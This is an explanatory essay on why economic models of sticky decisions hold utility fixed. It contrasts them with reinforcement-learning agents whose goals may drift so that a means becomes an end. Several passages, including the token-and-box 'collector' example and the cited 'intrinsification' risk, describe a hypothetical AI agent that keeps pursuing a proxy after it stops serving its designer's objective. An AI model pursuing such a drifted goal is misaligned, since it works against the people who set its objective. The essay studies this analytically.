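# Why economic models of sticky decisions keep utility fixed, and what changes when a learned agent's goals can move

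## Stored decisions, stored valuations and the objective behind them

In economics, a stickiness model describes an agent that keeps using an old action, plan or belief because revising it is costly. Economists use such models to explain why households adjust their spending slowly after a shock, or why firms leave their prices unchanged for months. The agent's beliefs about the world can be badly out of date, but its goals don't change, because the economist specifies a utility function at the start and holds it fixed.

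In reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science, agents learn by trial and error to collect rewards. Some of these agents also reuse old results, often by storing a number that records how good a situation is. Some AI safety researchers think that when a means to a reward scores well in this way, the agent can come to pursue it for its own sake. The agent's goal would then have changed, and the economist's original utility function would no longer describe it.

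### Utility, reward and value

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences over gambles meet four consistency conditions acts as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Economists usually justify utility functions with this theorem, and they don't claim that people carry the numbers in their heads.

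Utility belongs to outcomes. An action has only an *expected* utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, an essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives the example of someone whose sister has pneumonia. The utility function assigns 1 to her living and 0 to her dying, and doesn't mention penicillin. She survives with probability 0.9 if she gets penicillin and 0.3 if she doesn't, so giving the drug has an expected utility of 0.9 and withholding it 0.3.

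Penicillin is a means here (an instrumental goal), which the agent wants because of what it leads to, while the sister's life is an end (a terminal goal), which the agent wants for its own sake. In the same essay, a person who wants chocolate pockets the car keys, because the keys start the car and the car can get them to the supermarket. When the radio reports that an earthquake has destroyed the supermarket's chocolate, the person takes the keys back out. The keys had value because a chain of beliefs connected them to the chocolate, and they lost that value when the person gave up one of those beliefs. Yudkowsky writes that the value of a means depends strictly on beliefs about facts "given a fixed utility function", a condition that is easy to miss.

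Reinforcement learning draws a similar line, with time built in. At each step the agent is in some state, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number. Its policy is the rule that maps each situation to an action, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent accumulates as much reward as it can. The value of a state is the total future reward the agent can expect from there on, with later rewards counting for less. If γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, and r₀, r₁, r₂ are the rewards now, one step later and two steps later, then

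value = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

A state's value is the total reward that follows from it, averaged over chance outcomes. A state can therefore give no reward and still have a high value because of where it leads. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses this to make the older distinction between means and ends exact. Reward expresses the ends, and a means appears as a state with little or no reward but a high value.

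In an economic model that runs over many periods, the utility an agent gets in each period corresponds fairly directly to reward in machine learning, and the discounted sum of those utilities corresponds to value. The two fields differ on where the numbers come from. Juechems and Summerfield's *Where does value come from?* points out that machine learning researchers usually set an agent's objective from outside by designing its reward function by hand, whereas animals receive no score from their environment. The taste of an apple is just another sensory observation, and the animal has to work out for itself that it is good.

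### Why agents store results

Working out the best action from scratch takes a lot of computation. An agent with ten possible actions at each step, planning ten steps ahead, has ten billion sequences to compare. Standard economic models assume that people have already solved problems like this. In *Learning Optimal Behavior Through Reasoning and Experiences*, Ilut and Valchev (2024) find this assumption paradoxical, since trained economists with good software often struggle to solve such problems.

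An agent can avoid repeating a computation by storing the answer. Computer scientists do this routinely and call it memoization. *Memory as a Computational Resource* (Dasgupta and Gershman, 2021) reviews evidence that people do it too, in mental arithmetic, imagery, planning and reasoning about probabilities.

An agent can store the decision itself. In *Deeper Habits*, Khaw and Zorrilla (2018) had people decide whether to buy or decline individual assets. Switching was free, and subjects always had all the information relevant to a good decision, yet their past choices still influenced their present ones. Models of habit formation could not account for the pattern, and Khaw and Zorrilla argue that people relied on their past choices to save mental effort. They infer this explanation from behavior, but the experiment does rule out switching costs as the cause of the inertia.

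An agent can also store a valuation. *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) calls this caching. The agent attaches to an action or situation a single number that summarizes its long-run future value, which it can then look up with almost no effort instead of calculating. But the number doesn't record which outcome made the action good, so it stays the same when that outcome loses its value. The alternative is to plan afresh, by chaining together predictions about what each action leads to and adding up the rewards. An agent that plans this way adjusts as soon as it knows the world has changed, but planning is slow and becomes more error-prone as the chain gets longer.

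*Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* (Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray, 2011) proposes that an agent should plan when the expected benefit exceeds the reward it forgoes while planning. More exact knowledge of an action's value helps only if it would change the choice, so the expected benefit is the chance of such a change times what the agent would gain by it. The forgone reward is the agent's average reward per second times the seconds spent planning. If it normally earns 3 units a second and planning takes two seconds, it forgoes 6 units. In the paper's model, an agent plans a good deal early in training, when its stored estimates are imprecise, and later relies on those estimates because they have become more precise.

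So storage is not a defect in itself, because an agent that stored nothing would have to work out every routine choice from scratch. Storage causes problems when the world changes and the stored result does not, and then the kind of result matters a great deal.

### The token and the box

Suppose an agent can either fetch a token or pick berries worth 2. The token gives no reward itself, but one step later it opens a box containing a prize worth 10. With a discount factor of 0.9, the value of having the token is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The box refills after every round, and over many rounds the agent correctly learns to choose the token every time.

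Then someone empties the box for good. The token is now worth nothing, and the agent should switch to berries because each further trip for a token leaves it 2 worse off. Whether it switches depends on what it has stored, so three agents with identical histories can behave differently.

Call one of them the *routine-follower*. It stored only the action "fetch the token", and it doesn't keep track of what comes out of the box, much as a saver may leave bank statements unopened. Suppose that examining the situation properly lowers its utility by 3 and that it has ten rounds left. If the box is empty, looking raises its utility by 2 a round, or 20 in all (ignoring discounting). If the box is full, looking gains it nothing. Looking is therefore worthwhile once the agent thinks the chance of an empty box is above 3/20, or 15%. It fetches tokens until then and picks berries afterwards.

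This is the agent that stickiness models usually describe. In the economist Ricardo Reis's *Inattentive Consumers*, people face costs of acquiring, absorbing and processing information, so they rationally choose to update what they know and recompute their spending plans only occasionally, and ignore new information in between. In rational inattention models, a related family, the agent chooses how much information to process.

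The *estimator* stored the number 9 as its estimate of what a token is worth. It has two ways out. One is disappointment: if each empty box cuts the estimate in half, the number falls to 4.5, then 2.25, then about 1.1, and after the third empty box the berries win. The other is fresh planning. As soon as the agent traces the steps from token to box to nothing, it gets 0 and stops, without a single wasted trip if it heard about the box in time. (The tracing has to go all the way to the box. An agent that stopped at the token and looked up its stored worth would get 9 again.)

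Economists have also begun to model this agent. The people in Ilut and Valchev's framework have uncertain estimates of what each action is worth and improve them partly through costly reasoning and partly from the utility they experience. Barberis and Jin (2026), in *Model-free and Model-based Learning as Joint Drivers of Investor Behavior*, apply a similar idea to the stock market. Their investor raises its estimate of a portfolio split's value after a good return, lowers it after a bad one, and combines these estimates with a more conventional forecast. This produces inertia because a household that tries a split and does well sticks with it. In both papers, the stored estimates change and are sometimes wrong, but the objective stays fixed. Ilut and Valchev list the per-period utility function among the primitives of the environment, and Barberis and Jin's investor always aims to maximize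 the expected logarithm of its wealth at a future date.

The last agent, the *collector*, has come to value the token itself. The estimator stores a 9 as a forecast of future reward, while the collector stores it as the reward for getting the token. If the collector plans afresh, knowing that the box is empty, it still values a token at 9 and berries at 2, so it goes for the token. It even improves on its old routine by turning back for another token instead of wasting a step on the empty box. With more time to plan, it may find a shorter route or a drawer full of tokens. It has no false belief that better information could correct.

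*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls the process by which a means becomes an end "intrinsification" and suggests, in a section labeled speculative, that it could feasibly happen to AI agents. Marklund and colleagues analyze the same confusion of value with reward, but in their paper it happens when a person writing a reward function, or an algorithm learning one from human choices, credits a means with reward that belongs to the end. An agent that optimizes such a function is a collector from the start, without any drift. Both routes lead to the same behavior once the box is empty, so the example covers both.

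### Two objectives, *u* and *w*

Let *u* be the original objective, the utility or reward function that the stored decisions or valuations were first formed to serve. In the example, *u* assigns 10 to the prize, 2 to the berries and 0 to the token. Let *w* be the current objective, whatever the agent's planning aims at now.

For the routine-follower and the estimator, *w* = *u*. The routine-follower has an outdated action and the estimator has an outdated estimate, but when they deliberate, both work out how to get what *u* ranks highest. For the collector, *w* differs from *u* because it adds a value of 9 for the token itself.

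Nobody could have seen this while the box was full. An agent planning by *u* valued a token at 9, and one planning by *w* valued it at 18, which is 9 for the token itself plus 0.9 × 10 for the prize. Both values exceed the berries' 2, so all three agents fetched the token and opened the box. They still look alike just after the box is emptied. They behave differently only once they reconsider, and only if *w* has moved far enough. If the token had acquired a value of 1 instead of 9, the collector would choose the berries and appear cured, even though its objective had changed.

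The routine-follower and the estimator lose 2 a round under *u* until they adjust, and the collector loses 2 a round for as long as it runs. But the collector is doing well by *w*, under which switching to berries would lose it 7 a round. Whether it is making a mistake therefore depends on which objective counts. There is a clear reason to judge an artificial agent by *u*, since a designer chose it and presumably still wants the prizes. An animal or a person has no designer to consult, so it is much less clear that *u* should still count after *w* has replaced it.

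Economics has many results about the routine-follower and fewer about the estimator. Whether each also holds for the collector depends on whether the result requires *w* = *u* or only requires the agent to have some settled objective when it chooses. For example, one claim is that higher stakes make an agent reconsider sooner and so bring its choices closer to its original objective. A collector can also reconsider sooner when the stakes, measured by *w*, are higher, because it has more to gain from thinking harder. But this doesn't bring its choices closer to the original objective, because after reconsidering it still fetches another token.

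## What the economic models store, and where utility enters

In any model of sticky decisions, an agent that reconsiders needs a standard for comparing choices. The four models below differ in what the agent stores and what makes it reconsider, but the standard is always the original objective, *u*.

### Sticky information

In *Sticky Information Versus Sticky Prices*, Mankiw and Reis (2002) describe firms that change their prices every quarter but seldom update the plans behind them. Each firm's plan is a path of future prices, computed from the information the firm had when it made the plan. Every quarter, a randomly selected 25% of firms gather news about the economy and compute new plans, while the rest keep their old ones. A firm's chance of updating doesn't depend on how long ago it last updated or how badly its plan is doing. Firms update once a year on average, but in any given year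 about a third (0.75⁴, or 32%) don't update at all. Mankiw and Reis allow that firms may wait because it is costly to gather information or to recompute the plan.

What a firm would ideally charge is the price that maximizes its profit at that moment. With everything in logarithms, this price is

p* = p + αy

where p is the overall price level, y is how far the economy's output is above normal, and α is a small number that Mankiw and Reis set at 0.1. When output is 1% above normal, a firm would like its price to be 0.1% higher relative to other firms' prices. A firm that last updated three quarters ago charges whatever it expected, back then, that p* would be today.

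So the firm still has an up-to-date standard for a good price but applies it to old information. Profit serves as *u* here and enters through p*. It doesn't affect when the firm updates, so a firm losing a lot of money on an old plan is no quicker to update than one losing a little.

Old plans can slow down a whole economy. Suppose total demand suddenly and permanently falls by 10%. With α at 0.1, even a firm that knows about the fall wants to cut its price by only 1% as long as no other firm has changed its price. Prices therefore fall gradually, and the effect on inflation peaks after seven quarters. In the standard alternative, where firms leave the prices themselves unchanged for a while, the effect is largest immediately. Mankiw and Reis argue that the delayed response is closer to what econometric studies find.

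The delay shrinks if firms get the news early. When the central bank in the model ends a 10% inflation without warning, a recession follows and is deepest after six quarters. If the bank credibly announces the change two years ahead, about 90% of firms have already updated by the time it happens, and the total loss of output is only about a fifth as large. These firms need only the news, because each recomputes its plan with the right objective as soon as it has the facts.

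### Rational inattention

Firms that update at random can't decide to look harder when more is at stake. Agents in rational inattention models, which the economist Christopher Sims introduced, can do so, and they also choose what to find out about. As Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021) explain in *Rational Inattention*, a review of this literature, the agent maximizes

expected *u* − λ × information processed

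where λ is the price of a unit of information. (Sims's 2003 paper set a fixed limit on information instead of a price.) The amount of information is the expected fall in entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when all the possibilities are equally likely. One way to picture the cost is that the agent learns by asking yes-or-no questions and pays a fee for each.

Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, worked out what this implies when the agent picks one of several actions. In a given state of the world, it chooses action a with probability

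P(a | state) = P(a) exp(u(a)/λ) / Σ P(b) exp(u(b)/λ)

where u(a) is the utility of a in that state and the sum runs over all available actions b. P(a) is the default probability, which is the agent's chance of choosing a before it has looked into anything.

Suppose an agent has an old action with a default probability of 0.8 and a new one with 0.2, and the new action is in fact better by 1 unit of utility. At λ = 1, the new action's weight is 0.2 × e, or about 0.54, against 0.8 for the old one, so the agent chooses the new action with probability 0.54/1.34, or about 0.40. If information becomes half as hard to acquire (λ = 0.5), the weight rises to 0.2 × e², or about 1.48, and the probability to 0.65. Doubling all the payoffs has the same effect as halving λ, so this agent attends more closely when the stakes are higher.

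The default works like a bonus for the old action. At λ = 1 the bonus is worth ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39 units of utility, so the agent chooses the new action more than half the time only if it is better by more than that. The bonus comes from the default and λ, not from *u*, although someone watching might mistake it for a preference for the old action. With the same defaults, it falls to 0.69 when λ halves, and when information is free it vanishes and the agent always picks the action with the highest *u*.

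So far the default probabilities were given. In the full model the agent chooses them too, by working out the best way to gather information given its beliefs. Suppose it thinks there is a 64% chance that the old action is better by 1 and a 36% chance that the new one is. At λ = 1, its best strategy is to find out just enough to be 73% sure that whichever action it takes is the better one. This raises its expected utility by 0.09, from which the model subtracts 0.07 for the information, so gathering it is barely worthwhile. The default probability of the new action is then about 0.20, as in the example above.

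If λ is halved again, the agent learns enough to be 88% sure, and the default probability of the new action rises to 0.32. When the new action is better, the agent chooses it with probability 0.77, compared with 0.65 when the defaults stayed fixed. Once λ rises above about 1.74, the agent settles for being 64% sure, so it gathers no information and repeats the old action every time, much like the routine-follower who keeps fetching tokens without checking the box.

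The formula describes a single decision and has no memory. The agent enters that decision with a belief about the world and the leaning that belief produces. Maćkowiak and colleagues think the theory fits repeated decisions best, because an agent can then work out once what is worth looking at and reuse the answer. For example, a manager who reads hundreds of CVs a day knows which lines to check.

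In the same review, a manager sets a price without knowing current market conditions. The utility loss from a wrong price is r times the squared distance from the ideal price, where r measures the stakes, and the ideal price moves by a for each unit change in conditions. If conditions have variance σ², the manager's price moves on average by only a fraction of the ideal amount:

fraction = 1 − λ/(2ra²σ²), or zero if this is negative

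When all four quantities equal 1, prices move half as far as they should. If the stakes double, prices move three-quarters of the way. If λ reaches 2 and the rest stay at 1, the manager ignores market conditions altogether. Sims originally set out to explain this kind of slow adjustment.

So *u* has a larger role here than in the sticky information model. It determines both which information is worth acquiring and which action the agent takes once it has that information. The agent must know its utility from every action in every possible state before it can decide what information to acquire, and it is uncertain only about which state it is in.

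The exact formula depends on measuring the cost of information by entropy, which doesn't always match how hard it is for people to learn something. If an agent knows that a picture contains either 49 or 51 balls of some color, the entropy cost of finding out which is the same as if the options were 10 and 90, but people find the first task much harder. The general prediction, that agents learn more about things that matter more to them, holds for most reasonable cost functions.

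### Costly reasoning and learning traps

A rationally inattentive agent may not know the state of the world, but it knows what to do in each state. *Economic Agents as Imperfect Problem Solvers* (Ilut and Valchev, 2023) assumes the opposite. Its households know exactly how much money they have, what their utility function is, and how saving today affects their wealth tomorrow, but they don't know how much they should spend, because working that out is hard.

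The best policy, c*(y), gives the ideal amount of spending for each amount y of cash on hand. A household can make a noisy estimate of c*(y) by thinking about its situation. The noise averages out to zero, and thinking harder reduces it but takes more effort. The household also remembers its earlier conclusions and the circumstances in which it reached them. For each new decision, it starts from a guess that gives more weight to conclusions from similar circumstances, and it has a sense of how uncertain that guess is.

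The household uses this uncertainty to decide whether to think further. It wants its spending to be close to c*(y), and it weighs the expected squared error against the cost of thinking. In the solution, if the variance of its guess is above κ, the cost parameter, it thinks until the variance falls to κ. Otherwise, it acts on its guess without further thought.

In the version Ilut and Valchev fitted to data, the variance starts at 0.77 and κ is 0.48. A household facing its first decision therefore thinks, then moves 38% of the way (1 − 0.48/0.77) from its initial guess to its new conclusion. Later, in familiar circumstances, it stops thinking and follows the rule it already has.

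Utility enters through c*, since the best policy is by definition the one that yields the most discounted utility. Each time the household thinks, it gets a hint about how to maximize *u*, and the hints are right on average. But when it thinks depends on how wrong it believes it might be, not on *u*, so a household that is badly wrong but sure of itself won't stop to think.

Such errors can last because a household's spending affects the circumstances it will face later. Ilut and Valchev call the result a *learning trap*. For a trap to form, the household's uncertainty must be below κ around some level of wealth, so that it doesn't think. Its spending rule must also bring its wealth back to that level after a small shock, so that it never reaches unfamiliar levels.

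The model has two such traps. In one, a household with little wealth overestimates how much it should spend. Its savings run down until it reaches its borrowing limit, and it stays there. Every month is much like the last, so nothing prompts it to reconsider. In the other, a household with comfortable savings has a rule that is too sensitive to income. After a windfall it spends more than the extra interest it earns, and after a bad year it cuts back by more than the interest it has lost, so its wealth gradually returns to the same level. This household's rule stays the same even though its spending rises and falls with its income.

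In their simulations, 71% of households are in a trap at any time. A household outside a trap has a 6.9% chance of entering one in the next period, while a household inside has only a 0.8% chance of getting out. (The share would be higher still if 2% of households didn't die each year and leave their money to heirs who have to work everything out afresh.)

These traps help to explain some facts that standard models miss. About 23% of American households live hand to mouth, with less than two months' income in assets. The model gives 22%, but the figure drops to 0.7% if its households know the best policy from the start. Households in the model spend 30% of a small windfall on average, within the 20% to 60% range found in empirical studies, while fully informed households spend 5%. Ilut and Valchev chose κ so that the richest fifth of households would spend 15% of a windfall, as in the data,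 so matching that figure is no evidence for the model. The hand-to-mouth share is a better test because they didn't fit the model to it.

A trapped household cares about the future as much as any other household in the model, even though its behavior can make it look indifferent. A large enough shock can show this. If the household's circumstances become unfamiliar, its uncertainty rises above κ and it starts thinking again, which typically brings its spending closer to c*. Ilut and Valchev cite field studies with a similar pattern, in which people who move house become more likely to reconsider how they travel, exercise and use energy.

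Learning from the utility they experience would be one way out of the trap, but these households never do it. Ilut and Valchev leave this learning out because the utility of spending money today reveals little about whether spending it was wise. To judge that, the household would have to work out the whole future path of its spending. A household that overspends enjoys the money now, and by the time it is poor it has nothing to compare its situation with.

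### Learning what actions are worth

Ilut and Valchev add experience in their 2024 paper, which is the closest economic relative of the stored valuations in reinforcement learning. The agent now tries to learn the action-value function, Q(a, s). This is the total discounted utility it can expect if it takes action a in state s and chooses optimally from then on. The true function satisfies

Q(a, s) = u(a, s) + β × expected Q(best next action, next state)

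where β is the discount factor. Utility plays the part of reward here, and Q is a value. An agent that knew Q could simply take the action with the highest number.

This agent knows everything that determines Q but doesn't know Q itself. It stores an estimate, Q̂, along with a record of how uncertain each part of the estimate is and how the parts are related. It revises the estimate in two steps each period.

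The first step uses experience and costs nothing. If we ignore chance, the equation above can be rearranged to give

u(last action) = Q(last action) − β × Q(best action now)

The agent knows how much utility it has just received, and it can compute the right-hand side from its own estimates. If the two disagree, its estimates must be wrong somewhere, so it corrects them:

new Q̂ = old Q̂ + weight × [u(last action) − (Q̂(last action) − β × Q̂(best action now))]

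The weight depends on how uncertain the agent is. An agent that is already sure of its estimate changes it less.

In the earlier example of the token and the box, let the discount factor be 0.9. The agent's estimate is 9 for fetching the token and 10 for opening the box, and it corrects half of any error in an estimate. Someone then empties the box. Fetching the token produces no error at first, because the token itself never gave any utility and its estimate still matches the discounted estimate for the box (9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0). When the agent opens the box, it expects 10 and gets nothing, so its estimate for the box falls to 5.

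On the next round the token leads to something worth only 5, and the token's estimate falls from 9 to 6.75. Over the next three rounds it falls to 4.5, 2.8 and then 1.7, which is below the berries' value of 2. So the agent gives up on the token after five empty boxes. This is slower than if each empty box halved the token's estimate, because each correction changes the box's estimate first and reaches the token's a round later. Ilut and Valchev's agent may be faster than this simple learner, because a surprise about one action also changes its estimates of other actions it believes are related.

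The second step is reasoning. As in the 2023 model, the agent can put effort into thinking, but it now gets a noisy signal about the true Q. The signal could come from a limited amount of fresh planning, but Ilut and Valchev don't specify the method. They assume only that a more accurate signal takes more effort. If thinking took no effort, the agent would learn Q exactly and behave like the perfectly rational agent of a standard model.

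After revising its estimate, the agent usually takes the action with the highest Q̂, but it sometimes tries others. It chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q̂/δ), where δ rises with the agent's uncertainty, so a less certain agent experiments more. This closely resembles the formula from rational inattention models, where choices are random because the agent has imperfect information about the state. This agent, by contrast, randomizes on purpose, to learn more about actions it might have misjudged. Reasoning reduces its uncertainty, so it can experiment less and choose the action that seems best more often.

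The agent's estimates can stay wrong for a long time because it learns from experience only about the actions it has taken, and reasoning about all the others would take too much effort. But reasoning and experience both move the estimates toward the true Q, which *u* defines. Reasoning gives the agent signals about Q, and experience shows it *u* directly.

The update rule above has three quantities in it besides the weight and the discount factor. Two are the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong. The third is the utility it has just received, which it observes without error. However high the token's estimate climbs, fetching a token still yields a utility of 0, so the estimate can't stay high for long unless there is a prize in the box. (If the agent somehow registered 9 units of utility just for getting the token, the same rule would find no error, and the estimate would stay at 9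 with the box empty.)

The simple update from experience is sure to reach the true Q only if the agent keeps visiting every state that could arise, which is one reason it needs to experiment. Ilut and Valchev have set out the framework but haven't yet solved an application. They are working on one about consumption and saving, where they expect the model to explain why past income shocks affect later spending. It therefore isn't yet clear how many of the trapped households in their 2023 model would escape if they could also learn from experience.

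Economists have their reasons for holding *u* fixed, and in all four models the agent uses it to compute every correction:

| Model | What the agent stores | What prompts revision | Where *u* enters the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky information (2002) | A plan for future prices | A random date | The new plan aims at the profit-maximizing price |
| Rational inattention (2003) | Beliefs about the world and a default choice | Information worth more than it costs | In the choice of what to learn and of what to do |
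| Costly reasoning (2023) | Past conclusions about the best policy | Uncertainty above a threshold | Reasoning gives hints about the policy that maximizes *u* |
| Learning action values (2024) | Estimates of what each action is worth | Experience every period, and reasoning when uncertainty is high | Experienced *u* corrects the estimates, and reasoning gives signals about the true values |

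## Why economists hold preferences fixed, and what their other models do

The four models above assume a fixed objective rather than establish it. Economists have defended this assumption on very different grounds, and some have built models that partly drop it.

### The case for fixed tastes

Milton Friedman held that psychologists should study how people come to want things, while economists work out the consequences of whatever people want (quoted in Jacobs 2016, *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, a survey of the subject). This division of labor allows tastes to change, but leaves it to psychologists to explain why.

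The arrangement works well when the causes of the change lie outside the economist's problem. A rise in the price of bread probably doesn't alter how much people like bread, so an economist can take that taste as given and study the price. It works less well for the collector in the token example if it came to value tokens by repeatedly fetching them. Its choices then produced its wants, and an economist who leaves the wants for a colleague to explain will miss the connection.

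Stigler and Becker (1977) went much further than Friedman. The title of their paper, *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, is Latin for "there is no disputing about tastes." They think nobody argues about tastes for the same reason that nobody argues about the Rocky Mountains, which are the same for everyone and will still be there next year. People usually take the phrase to mean instead that everyone has their own tastes and argument can't change them.

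Stigler and Becker say that nobody can prove this directly, but they recommend it as a working rule that economists should judge by how much it explains. Suppose people start buying more umbrellas. An economist can say that they have come to like umbrellas more, but if sales had fallen, the economist could just as easily have said that they had come to like them less. An explanation based on prices can turn out wrong, because it implies that people buy less of something when its price goes up. Stigler and Becker complain that changing tastes provide "endless degrees of freedom", while prices and incomes follow known laws.

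The difficult cases for the rule are those in which people's desires seem to grow with practice. The economist Alfred Marshall had observed that the more good music people hear, the more they tend to want. Stigler and Becker's answer is that people don't want market goods for themselves. A household uses goods, time and skill to produce the things it does want:

utility = U(Z₁, Z₂, …), where each Z depends on goods bought, time spent and skill

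U never changes, but skill does, and it affects how much each Z costs to produce. Suppose an hour of listening costs someone $20 in lost wages. A novice gets one unit of musical appreciation from the hour and an experienced listener gets two, so the cost of a unit falls from $20 to $10 with practice. If the listener responds by going from 5 units a week to 15, their listening time rises from 5 hours to 7.5. Someone who counted only the hours would think the listener's taste for music had grown.

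Heroin works the other way around. On this account, the user wants euphoria, and each dose makes later euphoria harder to produce. If the user wants euphoria almost regardless of its cost, heroin use rises even as euphoria falls. Researchers can test the resulting prediction that a tax on a harmful addictive good should have a relatively small effect on how much addicts use, while a tax on a beneficial one, such as music, should have a relatively large effect.

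Stigler and Becker also treat habit this way, in what amounts to an early stickiness model. A consumer buys one unit of something in every period. Searching for the cheapest seller costs C and finds a price of p, but the consumer then stays with that seller, whose price creeps up by a fraction g with each purchase. The best number of purchases between searches is approximately

r = √(2C / gp)

If a search costs $10 worth of time, the good costs $5, and its price rises 1% with each purchase, the consumer should search once every 20 purchases. This costs about $6 per purchase, including the searching, compared with $15 for someone who searches every time. The utility function includes no preference for the old shop, though the consumer may look loyal or set in their ways.

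### Fixed tastes can also fit anything

Jacobs directs the charge of arbitrariness back at economists who hold preferences fixed. People buy ice cream in July and winter boots in January, even if prices and incomes haven't changed. An economist can keep their preferences fixed by adding the season to the utility function, and nobody would object. But the same method works for any change in behavior. The economist adds something else that changed at the same time, or supposes that something unobservable changed. Jacobs's main example of an unobservable factor is the accumulated skill in Stigler and Becker's own models.

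Experiments also cannot easily settle whether preferences are stable. If someone chooses tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Tuesday, either their preferences changed or they chose inconsistently. Jacobs points out that a researcher has to assume the person is rational in order to test whether their preferences are stable, and vice versa.

Philosophers have tried to define the dispute more precisely. In *Preference Change*, Strohmaier and Messerli distinguish derived preferences from fundamental ones, which roughly correspond to means and ends. The routine-follower and the estimator change only their derived preferences, while the collector has acquired a fundamental preference for tokens.

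Strohmaier and Messerli think that fundamental preferences change. Heroin interferes with the brain, and if preferences are states of the brain, it would be surprising if heroin never changed any of them. Stigler and Becker don't explain why this wouldn't happen. Their model of addiction also isn't obviously simpler than one in which tastes change, since it needs a hidden good called euphoria and a strong demand for it. Strohmaier and Messerli quote the philosopher Richard Bradley's reply that assumptions made to keep tastes fixed may be just as ad hoc as the taste changes they replace.

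These replies weaken the claim that fixed tastes are the more disciplined assumption, but they don't show that tastes change in any particular case. *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change* (Bradley, 2008) sets out three models that differ in the kind of change they allow. The classical conditioning model explains every change in preference by new information. The Jeffrey conditioning model, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, also lets the agent's prior beliefs change. Generalized conditioning lets fundamental desires change too.

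Someone who stops ordering fish may have read that the restaurant's fish is stale, which fits classical conditioning. They may have become more suspicious of restaurants in general, which could call for a change in their prior beliefs. Or they may have stopped liking fish, which only generalized conditioning covers. The estimator's switch from tokens to berries fits classical conditioning, since the estimator learned that the box was empty, but explaining the collector's attachment to tokens requires generalized conditioning.

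Allowing desires to change doesn't explain why they change. In *Preference change and conservatism*, Grüne-Yanoff (2013) criticizes Bradley's model as unrealistic and says it neglects an important mechanism of change. Part of Stigler and Becker's complaint therefore still applies, because an economist who drops fixed tastes needs to explain how tastes change.

### Rational addiction and the larger utility function

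Economists usually handle changing desires by enlarging the utility function so that it depends on both what a person consumes now and a stock built up from the past. The person's wants can then change while the function stays the same.

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, apply this to drugs, cigarettes and other habits. A person's utility at each moment is

u(y, c, S)

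where c is consumption of the addictive good, y is consumption of everything else, and S is a stock that summarizes past consumption of c. In the simplest version, the stock grows with use and fades at a rate d:

change in S = c − dS

A made-up example shows how this can look like a change in taste. Suppose smoking c packs in a period adds 10c − c² + cS − S² − 5S to utility, and the price of a pack is worth 4 units of utility. Someone who has never smoked (S = 0) and ignores the future buys 3 packs, for a net gain of 9. Once the stock reaches 2, the same person buys 4 packs for a net gain of only 2, but would get −14 by not smoking. The person now smokes more, enjoys it less and would suffer on stopping, even though the utility formula hasn't changed.

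Becker and Murphy's smokers do look ahead, so they add the future harm from each pack to its market price. If that harm comes to 2 units, the full price is 6 and a new smoker buys only 2 packs. Becker and Murphy call people potentially addicted if smoking more now leads them to smoke more later. Under some simplifying assumptions, this happens when

(ρ + 2d) × u_cS > −u_SS

Here ρ is the rate at which the person discounts the future, u_cS is how much a larger stock raises the benefit of another pack, and −u_SS is how quickly the damage from each further unit of stock grows. In the example, u_cS is 1 and −u_SS is 2. If d is 0.5, the left side is 1.05 for a patient person with a ρ of 0.05. That is less than 2, so smoking doesn't build on itself. A very impatient person with a ρ of 1.5 is potentially addicted, because the left side is then 2.5.

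When past use has a strong enough effect, there is also a tipping point. People whose stock starts below it give up the good altogether, and people above it consume more and more, at least for a while. Becker and Murphy use this to explain why few people smoke just a little, and why a stressful event such as a divorce can start a lasting addiction.

The model keeps tastes constant over time but no longer makes them the same for everyone. People can differ in how heavily they discount the future, which helps determine who becomes addicted. Stigler and Becker were stricter in 1977, saying in a footnote that stable preferences, applied consistently, imply no discounting.

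Economists can always keep a utility function fixed by enlarging it to include the agent's history. Suppose an agent's objective after history h is w_h. We can define a function U(outcome, history) that equals w_h(outcome) for every history. The weakness of this method is that U never changes, so no sequence of choices could show that the agent's "real" preferences had moved.

An economist can write the collector's attachment to tokens into such a function too. Let b(n) be what a token is worth in itself after the agent has fetched n of them. Fifty rounds with a full box don't show whether b(50) is 0, 1 or 9, so holding the larger function fixed doesn't let the economist predict whether the agent will switch to berries once the box is empty. The choice of function also determines whether a token fetched after that counts as a gain.

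The function is easier to test for smoking, because researchers can count cigarettes. They can estimate it from one set of data and test it on another. The main prediction of Becker and Murphy's model is that people's current consumption responds to future prices. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* shows that earlier evidence for this was very fragile, and proposes a better test using cigarette taxes that American states had enacted but not yet put into effect. Consumption fell when states announced a future tax increase.

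This is good evidence that smokers look ahead, but not that their tastes stay fixed, because a smoker who expected smoking to change their tastes would have the same reason to cut down.

Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, also tested the model and found that more addicted smokers respond more to price changes in the long run than less addicted ones. This does not fit easily with Stigler and Becker's account of heroin, in which harmful addiction goes with a weak response to price. Both models hold tastes fixed, so their predictions differ because of the detailed form of the function.

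### Giving a means some utility of its own

An economist can include the means to an end in the utility function, rather than the past. Jacobs mentions Michael Cohen and Robert Axelrod's suggestion that agents with limited powers of thought may do well to treat new information as new preferences. For example, if car keys reliably lead to chocolate, it may be simpler for an agent to like the keys than to remember why they are useful.

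Economists who study evolution have developed this idea furthest. Their models contain two objectives from the start. Fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring, corresponds to *u*, and the utility that an animal or person acts on corresponds to *w*. They often write as if evolution designed *w*, by which they mean that individuals whose utility functions lead to more offspring become more common.

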